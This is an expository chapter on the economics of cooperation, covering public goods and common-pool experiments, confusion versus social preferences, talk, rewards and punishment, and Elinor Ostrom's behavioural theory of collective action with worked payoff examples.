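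Other experiments confirm that people can learn from their earnings alone. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, players learned to contribute less even when grouped with computers that played at random. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published games and found that contributions fell faster when players had more influence over their own earnings, which makes the cost of contributing easier to notice. But those games differed in other ways too, and the comparison can't rule out that conditional cooperation helped cause the decline.

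### The dispute over better instructions

If confusion explains cooperation, clearer instructions should reduce cooperation. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave participants extra training and had them play with both computers and people. After the training, only 2.5 per cent of participants in one experiment and 4 per cent in another failed a test of understanding. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed between the two. They concluded that contributions to other people mainly reflect social preferences.

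Two published criticisms question whether the training had really removed the confusion. According to Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, 74 per cent of participants in the second experiment gave the wrong answer to a different question, which Burton-Chellew and two colleagues had used in 2016. The two questions were:

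- **Wang's question:** if the others give 30 tokens in total, how much should you give to earn the most? The correct answer is zero.
- **Burton-Chellew's question:** does the contribution that earns a player the most depend on what the others give? The correct answer is no.

People can pass the first question by accident. Someone who wrongly thinks the good needs 30 tokens would also answer zero, because the others have already provided 30. The second question may overstate confusion, because it asks what a player "should" contribute, and some people may have taken this to mean what would be fair. The true rate of confusion is probably between 4 and 74 per cent. Strømland and colleagues cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40 per cent failed a question like Wang's, and people who misunderstood the game had a different mix of types from those who understood it.

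Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so the experiment can't show that the extra training reduced confusion. They also note that participants still contributed substantially to computers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to social norms, with people who are used to matching other people carrying the habit over to machines. If so, contributions to computers don't measure confusion alone, and subtracting them from contributions to people would understate how much people want to cooperate. In a reply to Strømland and colleagues, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

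In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told only some participants which choices would earn the most for themselves and for the group, and compared them with the rest. The information had no statistically significant effect on their contribution tables, their contributions in a repeated game or their expectations of others. This is good evidence that a lack of this information doesn't explain cooperation, although some participants may have read the explanation without understanding it.

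These results are hard to explain by kindness or confusion alone. Many people contribute even when playing with machines, which kindness can't easily explain, and contributions fall faster when players see what they earn. But people contribute more when playing with other people, and start contributing again when a game restarts. A reasonable estimate is that half of cooperation is deliberate, but this comes from one experiment, and the share probably depends on the instructions and on how much practice people have had.

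### Whether experience increases or reduces cooperation

Ostrom argued in 2000 that people who learn the game better tend to cooperate more. Her main evidence was that contributions fell more slowly in the 40-round and 60-round games run by Isaac and colleagues than in ten-round games. This counts against the idea that people are only learning what contributing costs them, because that lesson should not take longer when the game is longer. But contributions had still fallen a long way by the end of those games, so players seem to have delayed the decline rather than learned to avoid it.

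In Zelmer's meta-analysis, however, people who had played before gave less. The evidence on whether experience changes preferences is mixed. Fischbacher and Gächter had half of their groups fill in the table after the ten rounds, and their answers were about the same as those of students who filled it in first. Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite a later experiment by Luciano Andreozzi and colleagues in which people became less willing to match others as they gained experience.

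Dal Bó and Fréchette's analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemmas helps explain why the results conflict. Experience reduced cooperation when another round was unlikely and a selfish player therefore had little to gain from cooperating, but increased it when another round was likely and cooperation could raise later earnings. In a public goods game with a known last round, a player who learns which choices earn the most will eventually stop contributing.

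## Talk, rewards and punishment

In the standard public goods game, a conditional cooperator can respond to free riders only by giving less. Outside the laboratory, group members can also talk to each other, reward people who contribute and penalise people who don't.

### Who pays for the incentive

Olson's remedy for free-riding was selective incentives such as these rewards and penalties. But somebody has to provide an incentive, and everyone who wants the public good benefits when somebody does. The incentive is therefore a public good too, and each member would rather leave others to provide it. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer raised this second-order free-rider problem in 1970, and Oliver developed it in 1980. She concludes that if collective action were always irrational, selective incentives could not make it happen.

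However, the second problem can be easier to solve than the first. In the five-person prisoner's dilemma, contributing costs a player a net 3, so a fine of 4 for not contributing would make all five contribute. Suppose a guard who collects these fines charges 15. With the guard, each person earns 17 instead of 0, so any one of them would gain 2 by paying the whole charge. Each would still prefer someone else to pay, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If the guard charged 20, nobody would pay it alone, even though an equal share would be only 4.

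Rewards and penalties also differ in cost. A reward of 4 for each contributor costs 20 every round if all five contribute. A believable threat of a fine costs little when everyone contributes, because nobody has to carry it out. Oliver (1980) therefore argued that rewards suit goods that need only a few contributors, while penalties suit goods that need nearly everyone. She added that penalties can cause hostility, which may disrupt the cooperation they enforce.

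A group could also penalise members who refuse to help pay for enforcement. In models by Karl Sigmund and colleagues, a fund that pays for penalties in advance is more stable than leaving members to punish each other, but only if it also punishes people who don't pay into it. However, members pay for the fund even when there is nobody to punish.

### Incentives that pay for themselves

Olson's own answer was that an organisation can fund its lobbying by selling something else. If a farm association sells 10,000 insurance policies at $110 each, and each costs $100 to provide, it has $100,000 to spend on lobbying, even if none of its customers want to contribute.

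The economist George Stigler objected in 1974 that a rival could sell the same insurance for $105, spend nothing on lobbying and take the association's customers. The by-product method therefore works only if the association has an advantage that rivals can't copy, such as a legal privilege or lower costs, or if customers will pay extra to support its cause.

A lottery can also fund both its own prize and a public good from ticket sales, as John Morgan showed in 2000. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and m = 0.4. Tickets cost one token each, and the prize is 16 tokens. Any money left after paying the prize goes into the common account, and players get refunds if sales don't cover the prize. In equilibrium each player buys five tickets, which leaves 4 tokens for the public good. Without the lottery, rational egoists would have given nothing. They buy tickets because each one raises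 the buyer's chance of winning and lowers the other players' chances. Each player expects to end up with 20.6 tokens, a small gain over the 20 they would have had without the lottery.

### Why promises should change nothing

Suppose the four players can talk before they choose, but nobody can enforce what they say. Game theorists call this cheap talk. A rational egoist who plans to give nothing has as much reason as anyone else to promise 20 tokens, because the promise costs nothing and might persuade others to give. The others therefore learn nothing from the promise. Even a player who believed every promise would earn more by keeping their own tokens.

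Talk can help players who dislike unequal earnings, because for them the game may be a coordination game. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) applies the same idea to common-pool problems and argues that people who value reciprocity or equality can use discussion to settle on a good equilibrium.

### A common-pool game with talk and fines

Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether this was true for common-pool resources. In some groups members could make agreements, in others they could fine each other, and in others they could do both.

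Eight players each divided their tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a common pool. The more the group put into the pool, the less each token in it earned. If the group put in X tokens, each earned

23 − 0.25X cents

The table shows what happens when all eight players put in the same amount.

| Tokens each player puts in the pool | Return per token | Group's gain over the safe investment | Share of the maximum gain |
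|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 14 cents | $3.24 | 100% |
| 8 | 7 cents | $1.28 | 40% |
| 9 | 5 cents | $0 | 0% |
| 10 | 3 cents | −$1.60 | −49% |

In the Nash equilibrium, each player puts in eight tokens. A ninth token would itself earn more than 5 cents, but it would lower the return on the player's other eight by enough to cancel the gain.

Players had 10 tokens a round in one version and 25 in another, and having 25 made cheating more tempting. If the other seven each put 4.5 tokens into the pool, a player with 10 tokens does best to put in all of them, and gains 1.9 times as much from the pool as by cooperating. A player with 25 tokens does best to put in about 20, and gains 2.5 times as much.

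Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarises the results of this series of experiments:

| What players could do | Tokens per round | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% |
| Fine each other | 25 | 39% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 25 | 85% |
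| Agree on their own fines (the four groups that did so) | 25 | 93% |
| Agree on their own fines (the two groups that did not) | 25 | 56% |

Without talk or fines, groups with 10 tokens did about as badly as the theory predicts, but players rarely put in the predicted eight. Many put more into the pool when its last return was above 5 cents and less when it was below. As a result, the group's total repeatedly rose until returns collapsed and then fell until they recovered.

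In the experiments with talk, players left their computers before each round, sat facing each other and discussed what to do. They then made their choices in private and learned only the group's total. Players with 10 tokens broke their agreements 19 times out of 368 (5 per cent), while those with 25 tokens did so 13 per cent of the time. Nobody could tell who had cheated, but a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the cheat keep to the agreement again. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014) notes that the 10-token and 25-token versions had the same number of players and the same returns from the pool. Talk therefore probably achieved less with 25 tokens because the temptation was greater.

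In the experiments with fines, players saw what each person had put in and could pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine someone between 10 and 80 cents. Rational egoists would not pay, because the whole group shares the benefit of deterring a cheat. Players nevertheless imposed many fines, especially when fining was cheap or the fine was large compared with its cost. They mostly fined people who had put a lot into the pool, but some players who had been fined took revenge on people who had put in little, whom they suspected of fining them.

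Once the cost of the fines is deducted, groups that could not talk gained nothing from being able to fine each other. Groups that talked once and could then fine each other kept 69 per cent of the maximum, only slightly more than the 62 per cent achieved by groups that talked before every round without fines.

The best results came from groups that wrote their own rules. Ostrom and her colleagues invited back players who had already experienced fines and let each group choose a joint strategy and its own penalties. Players broke the agreement only 4 per cent of the time in the four groups that agreed on fines, compared with 42 per cent in the two groups that did not. This is weak evidence that fines improved compliance, because there were only six groups and the more cooperative ones may have been more willing to adopt fines.

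Later experiments also found that talk worked better than fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes one in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens from a shared resource. Penalties did not increase the total harvest unless players could also talk. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, used a game in which the return on each token changed with the total, as in the common-pool game above. Informal agreements worked much better than letting players punish each other, which did not increase cooperation or the yield, with or without such agreements.

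### Why talk works

In Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis, communication raised cooperation in social dilemmas by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46), and larger in bigger groups.

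Talk could help players understand the game. In the common-pool game, the best total for the group is hard to work out alone, and Ostrom reports that players used their discussions to look for it. But this can't explain why talk also increases contributions in linear public goods games, where it is obvious that the group does best if everyone gives everything. A selfish player who understood that game better would give less.

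Ostrom reports that the effect of face-to-face talk lasts through the final round, when players have no later cooperation to lose. This suggests that fear of losing other people's cooperation is not the only reason players keep their promises.

Talk may also help people judge whom to trust. Robert Frank and his colleagues found that after a face-to-face discussion, people could predict better than chance who would cooperate. Such predictions matter to conditional cooperators. But discussion may not be essential, since Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey found that merely seeing the other players greatly increased cooperation.

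Talk may also increase cooperation by making people feel part of a group, or by bringing social norms into play, such as the norm of keeping promises. John Orbell, Robyn Dawes and Alphons van de Kragt found that discussion increased giving mainly when the money went to the people who had taken part in it. This fits group identity, but it also fits a norm of keeping promises to the people who were given them. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, argues for the norm-based explanation. Players' anger at broken promises in the common-pool game also supports it. These explanations are compatible, and no single one accounts for all the evidence.

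### Fining free riders

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported the best-known experiment on punishment in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Students in groups of four had 20 tokens each, and m was 0.4. They played ten rounds of the ordinary game and ten in which they could punish each other after seeing what each member had given.

A player could assign up to ten punishment points to each other player. Each point removed 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, two cost 2 and three cost 4, rising to 30 tokens for ten points.

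Suppose three players give 20 tokens each and the fourth gives nothing. The free rider earns 44, but would have earned 32 by contributing like the others. Three punishment points reduce the 44 to 30.8, which is less than the free rider would have earned by contributing. But by backward induction, rational egoists would never pay to punish, and so would never contribute.

The students punished each other, most severely those who gave far less than the rest of their group. In groups that stayed together, 82.5 per cent of students gave all their tokens in the last round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it. When the computer formed new groups after every round, average contributions were about 58 per cent of tokens with punishment and 19 per cent without.

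Punishment reduced earnings at first, because players were paying for penalties while contributions were still rising. Earnings later overtook those in the ordinary game. Gächter and two colleagues confirmed in 2008 that the gain takes time to appear. In their 50-round games, groups that could punish ended up earning more than groups that could not.

People who expect others to free-ride may be especially willing to pay for enforcement. Ostrom reports experiments from several countries in which the least trusting participants contributed more to a system of penalties and often became strong cooperators once it was in place.

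### Punishing people who contribute

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar experiment with 1,120 participants, mostly students, in 16 cities. Players could spend 1 token to reduce another player's earnings by 3 tokens. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008) reports that players in some cities, such as Athens and Muscat, often punished people who had given at least as much as the punisher, though this was rare in Boston and Melbourne.

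Average contributions with punishment ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. In several cities, the option to punish did not significantly increase contributions. If participants are as likely to punish generous people as free riders, punishment gives nobody a reason to contribute more.

Some of this punishment was probably revenge, as in Ostrom's common-pool experiments. Players did not know who had punished them, but could guess that it was someone who had given a lot. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare-dodging. With only 16 cities, it is hard to tell which of these differences matters, or whether both result from something else.

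### Punishment in 360 versions of the game

Experiments on punishment differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why their results disagree. To address this, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game at once. For example, groups had between two and 20 players, and games lasted between one and 30 rounds. Some players could chat, reward each other or see what the others had earned. In some games tokens began in players' private accounts, and in others they began in the common account and players had to withdraw what they wanted to keep.

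The researchers recruited 7,100 people online and ran the experiment in two stages. In the first, they spread 320 versions of the game evenly across the possible combinations and ran each about once. In the second, they chose 20 new combinations at random and ran each with and without punishment, using eight to 12 groups for each version.

They measured how well a group did by its "normalised efficiency", which is 0 if nobody ever contributes and 1 if everyone always contributes everything, with no rewards or penalties in either case:

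(group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everyone contributes − earnings if nobody contributes)

Punishment increased contributions but reduced average efficiency:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first stage | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second stage | 74% | 82% |
| Efficiency, first stage | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency, second stage | 0.72 | 0.68 |

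The fall in efficiency was clear in the first stage (p = 0.005) but borderline in the second (p = 0.056).

A small amount of punishment can cancel out the gain from an increase in contributions of this size. Four players with 20 tokens each and m at 0.4 earn 80 tokens in total if nobody contributes and 128 if everyone contributes everything. Raising contributions from 73 to 80 per cent therefore increases the group's earnings by about 3.4 tokens a round. A single penalty that costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3 reduces them by 4.

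Contributions without punishment were also much higher than in most earlier experiments, which left less room for punishment to raise them. Fehr and Gächter's students gave little without punishment, so its benefits were easier to see.

The effect of punishment varied widely. In the first stage, after the researchers had sorted similar games into 20 clusters, punishment reduced efficiency from 0.78 to 0.44 at worst and raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 at best. In the second stage, the corresponding changes were from 0.72 to 0.40 and from 0.63 to 0.81. These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because the largest and smallest of 20 uncertain estimates are partly due to luck. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between games account for only about a third of the variation in measured effects.

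They then used data from the first stage to build a statistical model that predicted how efficient groups in the second stage would be with punishment. The model's inputs were the rules of each game and how efficient groups had been without punishment. It explained 53 per cent of the variation in results. The average forecasts of 53 experts and of 500 members of the public explained almost none, and no individual forecaster did better than the model. With only 20 cases to predict, the size of the model's advantage is uncertain.

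To find out which features mattered most, the researchers scrambled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect on efficiency with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether players could chat | 60% | Higher with chat |
| Whether tokens began in the common account | 18% | Higher if players could withdraw any amount, lower if they had to withdraw all or nothing |
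| Number of rounds | 11.5% | Higher in longer games, but only with chat |
| Whether players could reward each other | 4.6% | Higher with rewards |
| How much a target lost per token spent on punishing | About zero | No clear effect |

Chat was by far the best predictor. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that it lets players agree on what they expect from each other and whom to punish. But the 60 per cent figure may overstate how much chat improves punishment itself, because chat also increases cooperation when there is no punishment. The model could adjust for this only by using the results of games without punishment. In the first stage, those results usually came from a single group, so they were a rough guide to how cooperative players would have been anyway.

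It is surprising that stronger penalties had no clear effect, since players in Ostrom's experiments punished more when each cent they spent cost the target more. One possible reason is that stronger penalties deter more free-riding but also destroy more money when players use them. Alsobay and colleagues also warn that their model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first stage.

### When penalties are worth their cost

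A penalty lowers the group's earnings immediately, and any benefit comes in later rounds. In Fehr and Gächter's game, suppose again that three people give 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing. If each of the three assigns one punishment point, they lose 3 tokens between them and the free rider loses 13.2, so the group loses 16.2. If the free rider then gives 20 tokens in every later round, the group earns 12 more each round and recovers its loss within two rounds. A penalty in the last round would be a pure loss because there are no later rounds in which to recover it.

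Punishment can also benefit contributors who do not pay for it. If one contributor assigned all three points, at a cost of 4 tokens, and the punishment worked, all three contributors would earn 8 more in each later round. Punishing would then be profitable, but each contributor would still prefer that another did it. When groups change every round, the benefits may go only to strangers.

Talking first can reduce the need for penalties. In experiments with unequal players, groups that talked before they could punish used far fewer penalties. Groups that began by punishing were less likely to reach an agreement when they later had the chance to talk.

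Rewards avoid the damage that penalties do. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups with punishment did better when they could use rewards too. But rewards cost money whenever people earn them. When players can use both, they tend to start with rewards but give them up faster than penalties.

Penalties are therefore most likely to help when contributions would otherwise be low, the same people will meet for many more rounds, and they have agreed in advance what counts as breaking the rules. They are likely to do harm when people already contribute or when players use them for revenge. In most of these experiments, nobody received the money that punished players lost. A village that fines someone for taking too much water can use the money to pay a guard, so penalties may cost real communities less than they cost laboratory groups.

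## Ostrom's behavioural theory of collective action

In experiments, many people keep promises that nobody can enforce and pay to punish free riders, although rational egoists would do neither. Elinor Ostrom argued that a theory of collective action should start from this kind of behaviour. She made this argument in her 1997 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, published as *A Behavioral Approach to the Rational Choice Theory of Collective Action* (Ostrom, 1998). The address put reciprocity, reputation and trust at the centre of the theory, alongside self-interest.

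### The argument of the 1997 address

Ostrom accepted that the rational egoist model works well in competitive markets. She reported in 2000 that behaviour in market experiments comes close to the predicted equilibrium within about five rounds. Her 2009 paper attributes the model's success to two features of competitive markets: competition drives out firms that don't maximise profits, and prices give the remaining firms most of the information they need.

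Markets can also hide unselfish motives. Suppose ten people each want to sell a bicycle that is worth $50 to them, and the only buyer would pay up to $150. One seller thinks $100 would be fair. If she holds out for it, the buyer will get a bicycle from someone else for little more than $50. The price would be the same if she were selfish, so we can't infer her motives from it.

The egoist model does much worse in a social dilemma, where an unselfish person can change the outcome by contributing. In a one-shot linear public goods game, it predicts zero contributions whether or not people can talk, see each other's faces or expect others to give, but all of these affect what people do. Ostrom concluded that the model is one of a family of models, suited to highly structured and competitive settings, rather than a general theory of behaviour. According to AcaWiki's *A Behavioral Approach to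 the Rational Choice Theory of Collective Action*, a summary of the address, she thought the "really big puzzle" was why cooperation varies so much from one situation to another.

Ostrom (2000), in *Crowding out Citizenship*, argued that Olson's conclusion does not hold generally, because too many groups succeed, but that the optimistic view he attacked is also wrong, because too many fail. The successes included human rights organisations under military governments in Latin America. Members of these organisations risked being killed for a cause that would also benefit people who stayed at home, so self-interest can't easily explain why anyone joined.

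Ostrom also worried about the effects of teaching the egoist model. Policy textbooks presented outside enforcement as the only solution to social dilemmas, and she thought this encouraged cynicism and distrust. She wanted students to learn that people can sometimes solve these problems themselves.

Critics often objected that much of Ostrom's evidence came from students. In *Building a better micro-foundation for institutional analysis*, Ostrom (2005) replied that research outside universities had also contradicted the selfish model and had given no reason to discount results from students. But the model's failed predictions alone don't prove that people have unselfish motives, since some players may have misunderstood the game.

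### Heuristics, norms and rules

Ostrom called for "second-generation" models of rationality, in which people try to do as well as they can with limited information and ability to calculate. The economist Herbert Simon had called this bounded rationality. People in these models rely partly on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work well enough. A farmer might clean his stretch of an irrigation canal whenever his neighbours clean theirs, without working out what each hour of labour is worth to him.

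They also follow norms and rules. Ostrom used "norm" to mean a value that a person attaches to an action itself, such as pride in keeping a promise or guilt about breaking it. A rule is a shared understanding that people in a certain position must, may or must not do something, and that they may face a penalty for disobeying. The boundary is blurred, but norms tend to be general while rules apply to particular situations.

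With Sue Crawford, Ostrom modelled a norm by adding a "delta parameter" to a person's payoffs. Suppose that in the game where four players have 20 tokens each and m is 0.4, each player must give everything or nothing. If the other three give everything, a player earns 32 by joining them and 44 by free-riding. But if free-riding on three contributors feels as bad to her as losing 15 tokens, it is worth only 29 to her, so she contributes. If the others give nothing, she feels no guilt about doing the same, and prefers keeping her tokens (20) to contributing alone (8).

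If all four players feel this way, they are in a kind of coordination game called an assurance game. Everyone prefers full contributions, but zero contributions is also an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on trust. Contributing always costs a player 12 tokens. Suppose it spares her the guilt, which is as bad for her as losing 15 tokens, only if all three others contribute. She will then contribute if she thinks there is at least an 80 per cent chance that they all will, since 80 per cent of 15 is 12.

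People learn norms from experience, so the delta parameter varies. Someone who has often gained from cooperation may decide always to cooperate first, while someone who has repeatedly been exploited may decide never to cooperate first again. Ostrom added in 2009 that people who care little about the future have less reason to adopt a norm of reciprocity, because its rewards come later. Norms also work better when a group shares them, because anyone who breaks a shared norm risks losing others' respect.

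Fairness is another such norm. People are more willing to contribute when they think the costs and benefits are fairly divided. If a group's members are all alike, an equal division is the obvious choice. But if one farmer has ten times as much land as another, the two may disagree about whether to share the cost of a canal equally, by area or by water use.

Ostrom argued that people evolved a readiness to learn norms, much as they did to learn grammar, and that their culture determines which norms they learn. She cited evidence that people, even three-year-olds, look for cheats when they reason about what is allowed but for confirming examples when they reason about what is true. These findings suggest that people are good at spotting broken rules, but the rules they learn need not help a group cooperate.

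### How reciprocity, reputation and trust reinforce each other

A person who follows a norm of reciprocity cooperates with people who cooperate, and withdraws from or punishes those who don't. If she does this regularly, she gains a reputation for it, and others trust her enough to cooperate with her. People with good reputations find more partners, which gives others a reason to reciprocate too. As cooperation increases, people have more opportunities to build reputations, which leads to further cooperation.

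This process can also run in reverse. If people see others taking advantage of contributors, they trust less and contribute less, which further reduces others' trust. Pessimism can also keep cooperation from starting. AcaWiki reports that cooperators expect more cooperation from others than defectors do, and that both are usually right because other people respond in kind. If two people would each reciprocate but both wait for the other to begin, neither learns that the other would have cooperated.

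In 2000 Ostrom described the participants as a mixture of rational egoists, conditional cooperators and "willing punishers". Conditional cooperators differ in how much free-riding they will tolerate, while willing punishers rebuke or fine free riders at their own expense. Some people are both conditional cooperators and willing punishers.

Suppose a group of ten has one egoist and nine conditional cooperators. The least patient cooperator stops contributing if anyone else free-rides, the next stops if more than one person does, and so on. In the first round, only the egoist gives nothing. The least patient cooperator stops in the second round, which makes two free riders, so the next stops in the third. The others follow one per round, and by the tenth round nobody contributes. If the least patient cooperator had been willing to tolerate one free rider, all nine would have continued. A willing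 punisher who made the egoist contribute after the first round could also have prevented the collapse, if the least patient cooperator gave the group another chance.

Ostrom used these relationships to explain why features of a situation that shouldn't matter to an egoist affect cooperation:

- In a small group, people can remember how each member has behaved. In a group of 500, each person would have to keep track of 499 others, and reaching an agreement would take longer. But a larger group also has more resources to spend on a public good.
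- Communication lets people judge each other's trustworthiness and exchange promises. Seven members of a group of ten might agree to contribute as long as all seven do. They can also scold someone who breaks the agreement, which does less damage than ending cooperation.
- Information about past behaviour lets people direct their trust towards those who deserve it. Ostrom thought that rules which make behaviour visible could matter at least as much as rules that change payoffs, although policymakers had concentrated on payoffs.
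- If people can leave, cooperators can avoid known free riders and deal with each other instead. This can't help much with a good such as clean air, which people share whether or not they choose each other's company.

Marco Janssen simulated the last of these in a two-person prisoner's dilemma. Players could cooperate, defect or withdraw, and each displayed symbols that others could learn to associate with trustworthy behaviour. Cooperation became fairly common in populations of 100, but it was less common in populations of 1,000 unless there were more symbols to tell players apart.

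The way people depend on each other also affects their incentive to free-ride. If Ann helps Beth, Beth helps Carl and Carl helps Ann, then Ann risks losing Carl's help when she stops helping Beth, because the chain may break. In a group where everyone contributes to a common fund, she could free-ride for longer before she noticed any loss.

### How norm-followers could survive among egoists

If egoists earn more than people who follow norms, norm-followers should become rarer over time. To explain why they might not, Ostrom used the "indirect evolutionary" approach of Werner Güth and his colleagues.

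Suppose people meet in pairs, and the first person decides whether to trust the second. If she doesn't, both earn 1. If she does, the second person can reciprocate, which earns them 2 each, or exploit her, which earns him 3 and her 0. An egoist would exploit her. If she expects that, she won't trust him, and both earn 1 when they could have earned 2.

A trustworthy person feels enough guilt about exploiting others to prefer earning 2 honestly to earning 3 by exploiting them. Guilt affects his choice but isn't counted in his earnings. In the model, people choose according to their feelings, but the types that earn more become more common. They may have more children or, more quickly, others may adopt their values. Preferences therefore evolve indirectly, through the earnings they lead to.

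Assume that trustworthy people and egoists make the same decisions when they move first. Only their earnings as second movers then determine which type spreads. These depend on what the first person knows:

| What the first person can tell | Trustworthy person earns | Egoist earns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other's type, with certainty | 2 | 1 | Egoists disappear |
| Only that most people are trustworthy | 2 | 3 | Egoists spread until trust breaks down |
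| The other's type, with 80% accuracy | 1.8 | 1.4 | Trustworthy people settle at 80% of the population |
| The other's type, with 60% accuracy | 1.6 | 1.8 | Egoists spread until trust breaks down |

In the second row, trusting someone brings 2 if they are trustworthy and 0 if not, so it beats the safe payoff of 1 only when more than half of the population is trustworthy. Above that share, everyone trusts everyone and egoists earn more than trustworthy people. Once the share falls to half, people stop trusting each other and both types earn 1. If a few people still trust strangers by mistake, egoists keep a small advantage and eventually replace the trustworthy.

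In the third row, people trust only those who look trustworthy. A trustworthy person looks it 80 per cent of the time, and earns

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8

An egoist passes as trustworthy 20 per cent of the time, and earns

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4

Egoists still don't disappear, because once more than 80 per cent of people are trustworthy, even someone who looks untrustworthy is probably trustworthy. It then pays to trust everybody, and egoists earn more again. Trustworthy people also need to make up more than 20 per cent of the population at the start, because otherwise it doesn't pay to trust even those who look trustworthy.

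With these payoffs, if the signal is right with probability a, trustworthy people earn 1 + a and egoists earn 3 − 2a, so trustworthy people earn more only if a is above two-thirds. Ostrom was therefore too optimistic when she wrote that trustworthy people would survive in substantial numbers as long as the signal was more accurate than chance. The finding that people can predict better than chance who will cooperate after a discussion supports her explanation, but doesn't establish that they are accurate enough for it to work.

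Willing punishers also face the second-order free-rider problem. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled a strategy of punishing free riders, anyone who fails to punish free riders, and anyone who fails to punish those non-punishers. Once this strategy is common, it can survive because anyone who refuses to join in is punished. A larger group needs proportionally more rounds together to reach the same level of cooperation.

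The same strategy can sustain any behaviour, however harmful, if the group punishes people for departing from it. The Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom as Behavioral Economist* similarly infers from her work that group loyalty can make oppression more durable than the egoist model suggests. In a simulation by Yamagishi and Takahashi, cooperation came close to 100 per cent when cooperators punished defectors and defectors did not punish each other. But real people are less selective, and participants in Athens and Muscat often punished generous contributors.

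### Sen's distinctions and team reasoning

Scholars disagree about how far Ostrom departed from rational choice theory. The economist Deirdre McCloskey thought she had gone beyond the idea that people maximise utility, while Vlad Tarko thought she was always trying to improve the rational choice framework. Lewis and Petersen (2023), in *Elinor Ostrom on choice, collective action and rationality*, addressed the dispute using the work of the economist Amartya Sen, who separated three assumptions that economists often combine:

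- A person's welfare depends only on her own consumption.
- Her only goal is to increase her own welfare.
- She always chooses what best serves her own goals.

Suppose Ruth can pay $10 to bring her neighbours benefits worth $30. If she pays because their happiness makes her happy, which Sen called sympathy, only the first assumption fails. If she wants them to be better off even though it will make her no happier, the second fails as well. The third fails if she pays because she accepts a rule that members of her community should help each other, even though keeping the money would serve her goals better. Sen called this commitment.

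The third assumption matters because unselfish people can also face social dilemmas. Two charities that advertise to win donors from each other may both end up with less to spend on their causes than if they had agreed to advertise less. Sen argued that people who identify with a group can avoid such outcomes by asking what "our" strategy should be and then doing their part.

Economists such as Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed a similar idea called team reasoning. In their best-known example, two people each choose A or B without talking. Each receives $10 if both choose A, $1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria, although A seems the obvious choice. A person who asks "What should I do?" should choose A only if the other is likely enough to choose it, and the other person faces the same question. In team reasoning,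 each person instead asks "What should we do?" and can choose A immediately because the pair does best when both choose it.

Team reasoning also favours cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. But a team reasoner can lose out if her partner thinks only of himself, so even she may need assurance about how he will reason.

Lewis and Petersen concluded that Ostrom usually rejected only the first of Sen's three assumptions. Her delta parameter supports this reading. A person who contributes to avoid guilt is still maximising her own welfare, which now includes her feelings. On their reading, Ostrom dropped maximisation only when she described how people design rules, and she did so because the task was too complex. The effect of one rule depends on the others. For instance, a rule about who may use a forest affects how easy it is to monitor the users. Ostrom identified seven kinds of rule. If each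 had only five versions, there would be 78,125 combinations, so people try a few and keep one that works well enough.

In an essay honouring Sen, she went further, writing that participants who could talk "used a different form of reasoning" from the one economists assume, asking which joint strategy would earn the group the most. Her husband and collaborator, Vincent Ostrom, thought that people form communities by making covenants, open-ended commitments to consider one another's interests, and explicitly rejected the idea that they do so by maximising utility. Lewis and Petersen acknowledge that Elinor Ostrom's writings aren't entirely clear on this point.

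Ostrom's theory can use both ideas, since it requires only that people are not purely selfish and have a limited ability to calculate. But the two ideas lead to different predictions. A player who feels guilt equivalent to losing 15 tokens will free-ride if free-riding gains her 16, whereas someone committed to a rule may not weigh the gain at all. Team reasoning may also be one reason why discussion mainly increased giving to people who had taken part in it.

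### The risk of explaining everything

A theory that adds feelings to payoffs could become impossible to refute. If someone contributes, a researcher can say that the guilt she would have felt by not contributing outweighed the cost, and if she doesn't, that the guilt was too weak. Neither statement explains her choice unless the researcher can measure her motives independently of it.

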